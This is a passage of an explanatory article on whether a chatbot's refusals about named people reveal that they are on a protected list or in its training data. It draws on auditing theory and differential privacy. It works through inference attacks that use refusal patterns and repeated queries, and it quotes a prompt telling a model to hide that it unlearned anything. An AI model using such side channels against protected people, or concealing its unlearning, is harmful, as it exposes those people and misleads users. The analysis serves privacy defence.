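# Whether refusing questions about particular people reveals that a language model holds data on them

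## What a targeted refusal is and which facts it can give away

A language model generates text from patterns in its training text, which contains a good deal about real people. Developers sometimes make a model decline questions about particular people, to protect their privacy or to keep the model from repeating something false about them. Suppose a chatbot with such a restriction answers the question "Where was A born?" for a hundred names and refuses for one more. The person asking doesn't learn that last birthplace, but does learn that the system handles this name differently from the others. They may then guess that somebody put the name on a list, perhaps because the training text contains something about that person.

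A targeted refusal is a refusal to answer questions about particular people or records by a system that answers the same questions about others. A chatbot that gives out nobody's home address is therefore not making targeted refusals. The people or records that a system refuses to discuss in this way make up its protected list, which may be an actual file of names or only a pattern of behaviour the model learned in training.

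Developers can build in a targeted refusal at three places:

- A filter outside the model. A separate program checks each question or draft answer against the list and substitutes a stock message when it finds a match; OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had one for a handful of names in 2024, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024).
- Further training. The developer trains the finished model on questions about listed people paired with refusals, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning to Refuse*.
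- A written instruction. The operator adds a line to the system prompt, the text that a model receives ahead of the user's question, telling it not to discuss the person.

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developers had never used certain data. Researchers call the data to be suppressed the forget set and the data to be kept the retain set. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) compared instructions and filters with further training on tasks of this kind. To suppress the Harry Potter books, they wrote an instruction that ended "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything." GPT-4 scored well, but it did so by refusing questions about Harry Potter, which suggests that the topic had been suppressed. On a different task, about fictional authors,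 a one-line instruction did not change the answers of a much smaller model at all.

### The facts at stake

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in a given set, usually the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues defined the problem for machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They inferred membership from differences between a model's outputs on training records and its outputs on new records. Those differences are a by-product of training, whereas a targeted refusal is a difference that the developer adds on purpose.

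An outsider's chances depend on what they can see. With black-box access they see only the model's outputs, while white-box access also shows them its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because the attacker works through interfaces that exist for normal use. Some black-box access reveals more than others. The attacker in Shokri and colleagues' experiments received a probability for every possible label, which people who type questions into a chatbot normally do not. A refusal appears in the reply itself, so an outsider can see it without those probabilities.

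When a model refuses questions about particular people by name, it might reveal three kinds of secrets. The first is list membership, the fact that a person is on the protected list. The second is training membership, the fact that the person's data was in the training set. The third is the sensitive fact itself, such as a diagnosis or a court case. It is easy to infer one of these from another, often without justification.

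*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) sorts records into three classes: those that were never in the training set, those that were in it and stay, and those that unlearning is meant to remove. Someone who learns that a name is not on the list has ruled out only the last class. The model may still hold that person's data and may well be using it to answer questions.

In other settings, learning one hidden fact reveals another. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, imagine a clinical assistant whose developer has suppressed the link between a patient and HIV treatment. An odd refusal on exactly that pairing discloses the link, even though the assistant never confirms it. They call this target leakage, as opposed to content leakage, where the model gives out the suppressed answer. Knowing that someone's record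 was in the training data can reveal just as much. Shokri and colleagues observe that if a hospital trains a dosing model on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the set learns that the person has the disease.

Knowing that a general-purpose chatbot was trained on text about someone usually reveals little about them, because the training text comes from all over the web and may include a person only because a local newspaper once printed their name. It may be more revealing to learn that someone is on the chatbot's list of blocked names, since people seldom ask for their name to be blocked without a reason.

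### Where the list comes from

What a place on the list implies depends on how the list came about.

A developer can draw up the list by searching the training set or by testing which people the model knows. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with twenty questions about each of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages, and kept the 466 people on whom it scored at least 80%. They used a tenth of those as the forget set. A model is very unlikely to score that well on people missing from its training data, so being on this list implies that a person was in the data. Being left off the list does not imply that a person was absent, because the training data very probably included the other 2,026 people, who also have Wikipedia pages.

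The developer can instead draw the list from requests. According to OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses if they believe it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They don't need an account, but they do need to supply proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to chats in which their details appear. OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest. A person whose request succeeds has shown that ChatGPT produced something about them, but it may not have come from the training data, because OpenAI notes on the same page that ChatGPT may also search the web for its answers.

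A refusal may also follow from a public rule that outsiders can apply without access to the data or to any list. If they can predict the refusal from the rule, they learn nothing new from it. "Give no medical history of any private individual" would be such a rule, provided that outsiders can tell who counts as a private individual. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, includes a commitment to safeguarding individuals' privacy, but nobody could predict from that commitment alone which questions a model will decline.

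Of these three kinds of list, only one drawn from the training data implies that the people on it appear in that data. If a name was listed in response to a request, this inference can fail, because the model may have made up the statement that led to the request. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), by the digital-rights organisation noyb, describes a complaint that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure instead of responding that it lacked the information. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block prompts that contained the person's name, but this would also block everything else about them, so a complaint about one false detail can lead the model to refuse all questions about a person.

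noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes a private individual in Norway who asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he was serving a 21-year sentence for murdering two of his children. No such crime had taken place. The story did give his home town and the number and sex of his children correctly, and the complaint described this mixture as dangerous, Fortune (2025) reported. The correct details may have come from training data, or some of them may have been lucky guesses, but the conviction cannot have come from a record of it. Anyone in his position has good reason to ask for a block, and an outsider who later met that block would be wrong to conclude that the model held a criminal record on him.

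The origin of the list also limits what experiments can establish. In a standard unlearning experiment, the forget set is taken from the training set, so anyone who identifies a member of the forget set has identified a member of the training set. This does not hold for a commercial chatbot whose list grew out of complaints, unless the company first searched its training set for each complainant and listed only those it found. Outsiders seldom know whether a company does this.

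### How much one refusal is worth

Systems fail to refuse some questions about people on their lists, and they occasionally refuse questions about people who are on no list. If p is the chance of a refusal when the person in the question is on the list, and q is the chance when the person is not, then by Bayes' rule each refusal multiplies the odds that the person is on the list by p/q. If p and q are equal, as they are under a public rule that covers everyone in the category alike, the odds don't change.

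Suppose, for illustration, that 1 name in 1,000 is on the list, with p = 0.95 and q = 0.01. Asking once about each of a million people would produce 950 refusals for the 1,000 on the list and 9,990 for the 999,000 who are not. Of the 10,940 people who draw a refusal, 950, or about 8.7%, are on the list. One refusal therefore raises the estimated probability that a person is on the list from 0.1% to 8.7%, which is a large increase, but the person is still probably not on it.

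A second refusal, on an independent question about the same person, multiplies the odds by 95 again and raises the estimate to about 90%. If the system makes fewer stray refusals, with q = 0.0001, a single refusal raises the estimate to about 90%. With the original rates, an answer lowers the estimate from 0.1% to about 0.005%.

| p | q | What the outsider sees | Chance that the person is on the list | Chance that the person is in the training data |
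|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | nothing yet | 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | one refusal | 8.7% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | two refusals, independent questions | 90% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001 | one refusal | 90% | 84% |

*Illustrative figures. The last column assumes that the training data covers 90% of the people on the list and 30% of everyone else.*

Real filters can come close to these rates. Thaker and colleagues used GPT-4 to check answers to 4,000 questions about fictional authors for the names of two listed authors. The system refused 95% of the questions about those two and correctly answered 99.8% of the rest, which puts q at 0.2% or less. If 1 name in 1,000 were on the list, one refusal from such a system would raise the estimated chance that a name is listed to at least 32%. Simple matching on the two names did even better by the experimenters' measure. It refused every question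 about the listed authors and answered all the others, and under those conditions one refusal shows that the name is listed. When a small Llama model checked for ten authors, correct answers got through for only about 10% of the questions about everyone else. A refusal from that system is almost no evidence that a name is listed, and the system itself is of little use. These experiments usually measure success by how reliably a system refuses questions about listed people and answers questions about others, so a system that scores well also has the large gap between p and q that an outsider needs to infer who is listed.

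A second refusal is weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests if stray refusals cluster, and they often do. Au and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse about one pair of entities may also refuse about other pairs that share a member with it. A filter that confuses one name with another will make the same mistake every time. Suppose that an unlisted person who has drawn one stray refusal has an even chance of drawing another. Two refusals then raise the estimated chance that someone is listed to about 15%, compared with 90% if stray refusals were independent. An outsider can partly guard against this by varying the questions and trying similar names.

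The rate q also differs from person to person. A model may decline to answer a question about an obscure person only because it knows nothing about them, and a user may be unable to tell this from a refusal that somebody built in. If the model declines half of all questions about unlisted people of the same obscurity, a refusal less than doubles the odds. The hundred answers in the opening case are therefore good evidence only if the hundred people are about as well known as the one whose name drew the refusal.

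How strongly being on the list suggests that a person is in the training data depends on where the list came from. The outsider needs two more figures: the share of listed people who are in the training data, and the share of unlisted people who are. Suppose these are 90% and 30%, again purely for illustration. If there is a 90% chance that the person is on the list, the chance that they are in the training data rises from 30% to about 84% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). If the list was drawn from the training data, the first share is 100% and the result is 93%. If the list was drawn from requests, the first share could be anything. If complainants are no more likely than other people to be in the data, the estimate stays at 30% however certain the outsider is about the list.

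This calculation assumes that a stray refusal is equally likely whether or not the person is in the training data. That is doubtful for a model that refuses when it lacks information, because its stray refusals will mostly concern people who are not in the data. If all of them do, the 84% drops only to 81%. But a single refusal at q = 0.01, which raised the estimate of training membership from 30% to 35% under the original assumption, now lowers it to about 8%, even though it raises the chance that the person is on the list.

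## What database theory says about refusals that depend on the data

Database researchers studied this problem long before chatbots existed. A tax office might release totals and maxima from its records but not any one person's income. People can combine several harmless answers to work out a single value, so the office can put a program called an auditor in front of the data. In online auditing, queries arrive one at a time. The auditor checks each answer before giving it and denies the query if that answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal a protected value.

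### A denial that reveals the value

Suppose the records hold five numbers, x1 to x5, and no outsider may learn any of them exactly. Someone asks for the largest of the five. The auditor answers 10, which is safe because any of the five could be the 10. They then ask for the largest of x1 to x4. The true answer is 8, which would reveal that x5 is 10, so the auditor refuses to answer.

The denial still reveals x5. If one of the first four numbers had been 10, the auditor would have answered "10", because that answer would not have revealed any single value. An asker who knows how the auditor works can therefore conclude that all four are below 10 and that x5 is 10.

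A denial can reveal data once a later query is answered. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example by Kobbi Nissim in which all values lie between 0 and 100 and nobody may narrow a value to a range of one unit. The auditor denies a request for the sum of d1 and d2. The asker can infer that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99, since otherwise the sum would not narrow either value that far. The auditor then answers that d2 and d3 add up to 50. That rules out a d2 of 99 or more, so d1 and d2 lie between 0 and 1, and d3 lies between 49 and 50. The auditor had checked the second answer only against earlier answers, without accounting for its denial.

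*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an auditor that works out everything an asker could learn from each denial and takes it into account in later decisions. Such an auditor would not have given out the sum of d2 and d3. But in the example with the maximum, a single denial already reveals x5, so the auditor needs a different rule for when to deny.

### Deciding without looking at the data

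Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the auditor decide whether to deny a query using only what the asker already knows. An auditor is simulatable if some procedure can reach the same decision to answer or deny from the past queries, their replies and the new query, without access to the records. Any two sets of records that fit the past replies must therefore lead to the same decision. The asker could run the procedure and predict the denial, so the denial adds nothing to what they know about the records. The journal version (2013) is titled *Denials leak information*, after the problem it addresses.

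Such an auditor can consider every answer consistent with the past replies and deny the query if any of them would reveal a value. After the first reply in the example, the largest of x1 to x4 could be 10 or any smaller number. Any smaller number would reveal that x5 is 10, so the auditor denies the query whatever the records contain. The asker already knew the query would be denied, so the denial does not help them tell which of the five numbers is 10.

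The auditor therefore also denies the query when the true answer is 10, even though that answer would have been harmless. It can still answer a query for the largest of x1 to x3, because no possible answer would single out one number.

Needless denials become far more common when the values have known limits. Suppose each record holds a 1 if a person has a disease and a 0 if not, and someone requests the sum for a group of a thousand people. A sum of 1,000 would reveal that everyone in the group has the disease. That answer is possible, however unlikely, so an auditor that denies a query whenever any possible answer would reveal a value must deny this one and every other sum. Shmatikov remarks that this seems to require an auditor that considers the actual values, but denials leaked information because the auditor considered those values.

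Simulatability is more than safety strictly requires. An auditor could deny the request for the largest of x1 to x4 when the answer is below 10 and also when x1 is 10, and answer it otherwise. Its decision would still depend on the records, but the asker couldn't tell from a denial whether x1 or x5 is the 10. If exactly one of the five numbers is 10, and each is equally likely to be it, this denial raises the chance that it is x5 from 20% to 50%. The original auditor's denial raises it to 100%, and a simulatable auditor's denial leaves it at 20%. Simulatability makes the refusal rates p and q equal.

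### Refusing compared with lying

Research on controlled query evaluation deals with yes-or-no questions about particular facts, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot about a named person. A system can protect such facts by refusing to answer or by giving a false answer, which the literature calls lying. In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert trace refusal to Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet (1983) and lying to Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian (1995).

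Database researchers call the program that decides on each reply a censor. It keeps a log of what the asker knows and a policy, which is a set of potential secrets such as "this person has cancer". The asker may learn that a potential secret is false, but must never be able to rule out that it is false. Biskup and Weibert's definition requires that, for each potential secret, there is another possible database in which the secret is not true and which would have produced exactly the same replies.

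*Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) illustrates the methods with the health record of a patient called Lisa, who has a broken arm and a broken leg. The secret is that she has both a low workload and high costs. The asker already knows that a broken arm means a low workload and that a broken leg means high costs. When the asker asks about the arm, the censor truthfully answers yes. A truthful answer about the leg would then reveal the secret, so a refusing censor declines to answer, and a lying censor says the leg is not broken.

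The refusal protects Lisa only if the censor would also have refused if her leg had been healthy. Under Biskup's rule, the censor therefore checks both the question and its negation. If either a yes or a no would reveal a secret, it refuses whatever the true answer is. The asker could predict this refusal, as with a simulatable auditor, but the censor again withholds harmless answers as a result. Public authorities follow similar logic when they "neither confirm nor deny" that they hold a record.

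A lying censor checks only the true answer, so it can truthfully say that a healthy leg is healthy. But its answers must be consistent with one another. Suppose a patient has cancer, and the policy protects both cancer and AIDS. If the censor admitted that the patient has at least one of the two and then answered no to each, the contradiction would expose the lie. It must therefore also deny that the patient has either disease. A censor can also combine lying and refusal, lying when the true answer would reveal a secret but its opposite would not, and refusing only when both would.

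| Would the true answer reveal a secret? | Would the opposite answer reveal one? | Refusing | Lying | Combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | true answer | true answer, unless it reveals that at least one secret is true | true answer |
| yes | no | refusal | false answer | false answer |
| no | yes | refusal | true answer | true answer |
| yes | yes | refusal | cannot arise | refusal |

*The table leaves out questions whose answers the asker can already deduce from earlier replies.*

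Biskup and Weibert consider the main disadvantage of refusal to be that the asker notices it immediately. Its advantage is that every answer the system gives is true, which matters in a hospital where doctors and nurses rely on those answers to choose medication. *Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) compares the methods in twelve cases, which differ in the kind of secret, whether the asker knows the policy, and whether the censor refuses, lies or does both. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) found that refusal can give more useful answers than lying while preserving the same secrets when the system must hide whether the answer is yes or no and the asker does not know which questions are sensitive.

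An asker who knows the policy can work out which answers would have been harmful and therefore why the censor refused, so the censor has to withhold more. Biskup and Weibert assume an asker of this kind. Their definition protects the sensitive fact but not list membership, because the asker already knows what is on the list. A chatbot's developer usually keeps the list secret, and the people on it may have good reason to want that. To protect them, the system would have to treat list membership as another secret, so that every refusal could also have come from a possible list without the name of the person asked about.

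### When the database does not know

Biskup and Weibert mainly asked whether a database that lacks some information can safely admit it, and often it can't. Suppose a clinic leaves the diagnosis field blank only for patients with HIV. Anyone who knows this can infer the diagnosis from the reply "I don't know". Biskup and Weibert's censor refuses, instead of saying "I don't know", whenever either a yes or a no to the same question would reveal a secret. They proved that no refusing censor can be safe with fewer extra refusals if the asker knows both the policy and how the censor works.

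A censor can meet their definition and still reveal a great deal. Suppose that of 10,000 patients, 100 have cancer on record, 9,800 have a record that rules it out, and 100 have no entry. If someone asks whether a given patient has cancer, the censor can truthfully answer no for the 9,800. It refuses for the other 200, half of whom have cancer on record. A refusal therefore raises the chance that a patient has cancer on record from 1% to 50%. The censor still counts as safe because the asker cannot be sure that the patient has an entry at all. A definition that limits how much the odds may change has to use probabilities, as differential privacy does.

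More recent work on controlled query evaluation also compares databases. In *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability (extended version)* (2020), the censor must return the same answers it would return on some database without confidential data, so that the asker cannot tell which of the two they are querying. Unlearning has a similar aim.

Several censors may meet such a standard while withholding different things. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) describes a method that gives only the answers all the optimal censors would give, which avoids an arbitrary choice among them. This preserves confidentiality for yes-or-no questions that join conditions with "and", but not for questions that also use "or".

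### What else the system has to hide

A system may have to hide ordinary facts as well, if people could deduce the secret from them. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* (Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an employee table in which Bobby has chosen to hide his hourly pay. Bobby and Carrie are both faculty members in California, and people with the same role in the same state earn the same. Anyone who knows this and can see that Carrie earns $200 an hour can work out what Bobby earns.

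Pappachan and colleagues set a strict standard called full deniability. The asker must not be able to infer more about a secret entry than if every entry in the table were blank. Even ruling out one possible value counts as a leak, whereas earlier systems were designed only to keep people from reconstructing the exact value.

To reach this standard, their algorithm looks for known rules that link a hidden entry to visible ones, and blanks another entry wherever the asker could use such a rule. For example, it could blank Bobby's state so that the asker can't tell whether the rule about pay applies. But zip codes determine states, and Bobby shares a zip code with Danny, whose state is visible, so the algorithm must also blank one of their zip codes. It continues until the asker can't use any rule to learn about a hidden entry.

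They tested the method on a synthetic table of tax records with about 10,000 rows, using the data-repair program HoloClean as the attacker. When only the secret entries were blank, HoloClean recovered the missing states every time. After the algorithm had blanked the additional entries, HoloClean recovered 14 of 90, or about 16%. That is only slightly better than guessing states by how often they appear in the visible data, which was right 3% to 10% of the time. An algorithm that chose entries at random blanked 5.3 times as many.

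Full deniability assumes that the asker does not know which entries are secret and which the algorithm blanked as cover. Suppose the algorithm blanked Danny's zip code to protect Bobby's state, which is secret. An asker who learns why Danny's zip code is missing can deduce that the two live in the same state, and can then get Bobby's state from Danny's, which is still visible.

If the asker can guess that pay is more likely to be secret than a zip code, Pappachan and colleagues suggest having the algorithm blank the pay in every row where it blanks anything else, so that missing pay no longer marks a row as secret. This works only if every row is equally likely to contain a secret. They acknowledge a weakness that resembles the one in the example with the maximum. Because their algorithm is deterministic, an asker who knows it could run it on every table that fits the visible entries and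 discard those that would have produced different blanks.

### Public rules and secret lists

For a chatbot, simulatability would mean that an outsider could have predicted the refusal from what they already knew. Refusals under a public rule meet this condition if the developer applies the rule without consulting the data. But if the rule covers only private individuals, and the developer decides who is private by counting how often each name appears in the training set, the refusals still depend on the data.

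A secret refusal list drawn from the training data fails in the same way as the auditor that gave away x5. The system refuses only because of something in the training set, so a refusal is evidence about that set. Liu and colleagues made such a list from people about whom their model held a lot of information.

A secret list drawn from requests also fails, because outsiders can't predict who has complained. They learn from a refusal that the person is on the list, but this may have no bearing on whether the training data includes that person. Someone who already had the list could predict every refusal without access to the training data, so they would learn nothing about that data from the refusals.

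Publishing the list of people the model refuses to answer questions about would make its refusals predictable, but it would also reveal everyone on the list at once. If the developer had drawn the list from the training data, publishing it would also reveal that those people are in that data.

### Where the analogy is weak

An auditor can calculate what an answer would reveal because its queries and records have a fixed form. A chatbot receives and produces free text, so nobody can list all the possible replies to "Tell me about A", let alone work out what each would reveal to someone who can also search the web. The theory also requires a record of what each asker has already learnt, and Pappachan and colleagues have to assume that askers do not share their answers. Chatbot users can open several accounts and publish the replies.

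Errors make the inferences less certain. In the example with the maximum, the denial proves that x5 is 10 because the auditor makes no mistakes and has only one possible reason to deny the query. A language model also makes stray refusals, for instance when it misreads a question or applies an unrelated safety rule. Much like the extra blanks in Bobby's table, these make it harder to tell which refusals are for people on the list, but only if both kinds look the same. If a stock message appears only for listed names, it still shows that a name is on the list.

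The owner of a database can look up what it contains, but a model's developer can't be sure from searching the training text which facts the model will reproduce or which falsehoods it will make up. The developer would therefore struggle to draw up a complete list of questions to refuse based on the data, but could apply a public rule without knowing what the model has retained.

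## What differential privacy allows when a model refuses by name

The censor that refused questions about 200 patients met its definition even though each refusal raised the chance of a cancer record from 1% to 50%. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how far such probabilities can move. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one entry. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

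Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form. The probabilities come from random choices the algorithm makes, such as adding noise to a count. If δ is 0, adding or removing one entry can make no output more than e^ε times as likely as before. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 3, so a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. The term δ allows small departures from this limit, and developers normally keep it tiny.

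### What counts as one entry

A system that refuses by name uses two datasets, the training set and the list of protected names, and a differential privacy guarantee for one does not cover the other.

Each entry on the protected list is one name. For two lists that are identical except that only one includes A, differential privacy limits how much the system's replies can reveal about whether A is on the list.

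The developer has to choose what counts as one entry in the training set, such as a single document or everything one user wrote. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data, warns that protecting single examples may not stop a model from memorising something that recurs across a user's examples, such as a bank account number. It recommends protecting all of a user's data together, or a larger unit, whenever possible.

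Even this may give little protection to the people the text is about. One option in the guide treats each email as belonging only to its sender. Under that option, if 30 colleagues have written about someone, removing that person from the data means changing 30 users' entries, and the permitted factor grows from e^ε to e^(30ε).

### How narrow a reliable refusal can be

Suppose a developer wants a differentially private guarantee for the list, and an outsider asks one question about A. Let S be the set of all replies that refuse. The system gives such a reply with probability p if A is on the list and q if not, so the definition requires

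p ≤ e^ε × q + δ

Now let S be the set of all replies that answer the question. Their probabilities are 1 − p and 1 − q. The definition applies whichever list comes first, so it also requires

1 − q ≤ e^ε × (1 − p) + δ

Because of the limits on refusals and answers, a refusal is not strong evidence that A is on the list, nor is an answer strong evidence that A is not.

With δ = 0, the rates from the earlier example, p = 0.95 and q = 0.01, require e^ε to be at least 0.95/0.01 = 95, so ε must be at least 4.55. This is a weak guarantee, because a single refusal can raise the odds that someone is on the list 95-fold.

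A system that refuses 95% of questions about listed people answers the other 5%. At ε = 1, the limit on answers allows it to answer at most 2.72 × 5% = 13.6% of questions about everyone else, so it must refuse at least 86% of them. At ε = 3, the limit on answers no longer matters, but the limit on refusals requires the system to refuse at least 0.95/20.1, or about 4.7%, of questions about everyone else.

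| ε | Lowest q if p = 50% | Lowest q if p = 95% | Lowest q if p = 99% | Highest chance of being listed after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 92% | 98% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 18% | 86% | 97% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 63% | 93% | 0.73% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 4.7% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 4.55 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 8.7% |

*Calculated with δ = 0. The last column assumes that 1 name in 1,000 is on the list.*

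A filter that never misses a listed name has p = 1. With δ = 0, the limit on answers then becomes 1 − q ≤ 0, so the filter must refuse questions about everybody, whatever ε is. Error-free name matching of the kind that Thaker and colleagues tested can satisfy differential privacy with a finite ε only if δ is 1, which permits anything.

A moderately large δ is also dangerous. With δ = 0.05, a system could refuse 5% of questions about listed people and none about anyone else. It would satisfy both inequalities, but every refusal would prove that the person is on the list. A δ of 0.00001 avoids this problem for all but very long lists, and it lowers the 86% floor by only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

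So a system cannot combine reliable, narrow refusals with a strong differential privacy guarantee for the list. The derivation uses only the replies, so it applies to filters, further training and written instructions. Disguising the refusals doesn't help. If the system gives a false birthplace for listed people, or falsely says it has no answer, an outsider who knows the true birthplace can check how often the system gives it. The same limit applies to the probability that a reply contains the true birthplace.

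The result depends on whom the promise of reliable refusal covers. The 86% floor applies to everyone about whom the system would refuse 95% of questions if they were on the list. If a public rule restricts the list to private individuals, the floor applies only to them, and the system can answer questions about public figures freely.

### Refusing at random

A system can satisfy differential privacy by making some of its refusals at random. The method comes from randomised response, a survey technique Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Respondents use a chance device, so nobody can tell from one person's reply what is true of them. In a version for refusals with ε = 1, the system would refuse questions about 73% of listed people and 27% of everyone else. Anyone whose name drew a refusal could attribute it to chance, but the system would still answer questions about more than a quarter of the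 people it was supposed to protect.

Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, propose a guarantee against exclusion attacks, in which a refusal to answer reveals the secret. They imagine a building that tracks where people are and keeps only visits to the smokers' lounge secret. If Alice asks where Bob is and the system refuses to tell her, she knows that he is in the lounge. Their method withholds every sensitive record and also withholds each non-sensitive record with probability e^(−ε).

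For a protected list, this means refusing all questions about listed people and, at ε = 1, questions about 37% of everyone else. A refusal still multiplies the odds of being on the list by no more than 2.72. The 37% is far below the 86% in the table because this guarantee doesn't limit what an answer can reveal, so an answer now proves that a person is not on the list. That seems acceptable for most lists, since the people on them have much more to lose from exposure than the people who are not. However, refusing questions about only 1% of unlisted people would still require an ε of about 4.6.

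The guarantee against exclusion attacks also assumes that the outsider knows of no connections between records. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) covers the case where this assumption fails. Suppose an outsider knows that a married couple would ask for a block either together or not at all. Refusals for both names can then multiply the odds that the couple is on the list by e^(2ε), or 7.4 at ε = 1.

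#### Repeated questions

Someone can also ask about the same person repeatedly. Under the composition rule, which Doudalis and colleagues also use, the ε values of successive replies add up if the system makes a fresh random choice each time. Ten questions at ε = 1 may therefore lose as much privacy as one question at ε = 10. With the one-sided method, the system always refuses all ten questions about a listed person, but has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of refusing all ten about an unlisted person. Ten refusals would raise the chance that someone is on the list from 0.1% to about 96%.

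The developer can avoid this by randomly deciding once for each name whether to refuse, using the right probabilities, and reusing that decision. The system could, for example, compute the decision from the name and a secret key. Asking again then produces the same decision and reveals nothing more, so the total privacy loss stays at ε.

But the system has to recognise the person however the question describes them. If "J. Smith", "Jane Smith" and "the dentist on Mill Road" each get a separate coin toss, the outsider gets three tosses for one person. A system that tosses a coin for each wording of a question has the same weakness.

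Changes to the list can also reveal who was added. If the coins stay the same and the system answers questions about A in May but refuses them in June, A must have joined the list in between. Tossing new coins for everyone at the same time would hide the change, but this uses up another ε of the privacy budget.

Diffix, a system for querying sensitive databases, used a similar idea. It added "sticky" noise to its answers, so that repeating a question produced the same noise and nobody could average it away. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) describes how an attacker could use this noise to infer a secret attribute of someone whose record was unique in the data. A coin for refusals therefore has to be fixed and also independent of the person's data and of how the question describes them.

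#### What the work on whistleblowers adds

A related problem arises when an auditor acts on confidential reports, because the organisation under audit sees the audit and may guess that an employee complained. Richter and Kusner (2026) study this problem in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, with ε set to 0. The limit on refusals then becomes p ≤ q + δ, so refusal rates of 95% and 1% would require a δ of at least 0.94.

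If an auditor sometimes picks an organisation at random and otherwise picks the one with the most reports, their chance of finding the most-reported organisation is provably at most δ higher than if they always picked at random. With ten organisations and δ = 0.1, random choice misses the most-reported one 90% of the time, and this auditor misses it at least 80% of the time.

Richter and Kusner's own method does much better. It adds noise to the running count of reports about each organisation and audits the one with the highest noisy count. The noise hides any single report, but not a large enough lead.

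The method does not work for a list of names, because each person on it is a single entry and no count grows large enough to exceed the noise. It would suit a developer who wanted to stop a chatbot from discussing a subject once many people had complained about it, while hiding whether any particular person had.

In that setting, an audit also clears the earlier reports about that organisation, so the privacy loss from one report need not keep growing. But names normally stay on a refusal list and affect the reply to every later question.

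### Why private training does not cover the list

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the model's weights in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of examples. DP-SGD caps how much any one example can contribute to a step and adds random noise. The developer adds up the privacy loss from all the steps to get the final ε and δ.

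The resulting guarantee covers the weights and anything someone later computes from them without going back to the training data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* calls this post-processing. Whether a refusal filter qualifies depends on whether its list of names came from the training data.

If the list of refused names comes from people's requests, the filter doesn't use the training data, so the differential privacy guarantee for that data still holds. But DP-SGD doesn't hide who is on the list.

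If the developer drew the list from the training data, the filter depends on that data too. Adding one record may put a name on the list and so change the system's replies. Suppose that DP-SGD gave the model an ε of 1, and that the filter refuses 95% of the time when the name is on the list and 1% of the time when it isn't. The whole system then has an ε of at least 4.55 for that record. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about filters that block training text from the output. One matching example decides whether such a filter acts, so no amount of noise in the training makes the filter private.

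A developer could make the list of names differentially private, for instance by adding noise to the number of records that mention each name and listing the names with high noisy counts. The protection again depends on what counts as an entry. If each record is an entry with an ε of 1, someone who appears in five records has a combined ε of 5, which permits a refusal rate of 95% with those records in the training set and 1% without them. The system can then refuse reliably for people who appear often and rarely for others. The guarantee hides whether any one record was in the training set, but not whether the set contained anything about the person.

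The developer might instead train the model further to refuse, as Liu and colleagues did. Using DP-SGD for this training, and treating all the examples about one name as a single entry, would give the list of names a differential privacy guarantee. But a strong guarantee would also prevent the model from learning to reliably refuse questions about only those names.

A company could also try to cast doubt on an accusation afterwards. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed how a model's owner can forge a training log in which data without the disputed record produces nearly the same weights. This worked for at least 98.8% of the records in one collection of images and 87.8% in another, though not for unusual records. Such a log would account for the weights, but not for why a filter drawn from the training data refuses to discuss the person.

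#### The deduplication experiment

Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much a step outside DP-SGD can undermine its privacy guarantee. They studied deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies from the data before training. Developers often deduplicate partly for privacy, because models memorise repeated text and images more readily.

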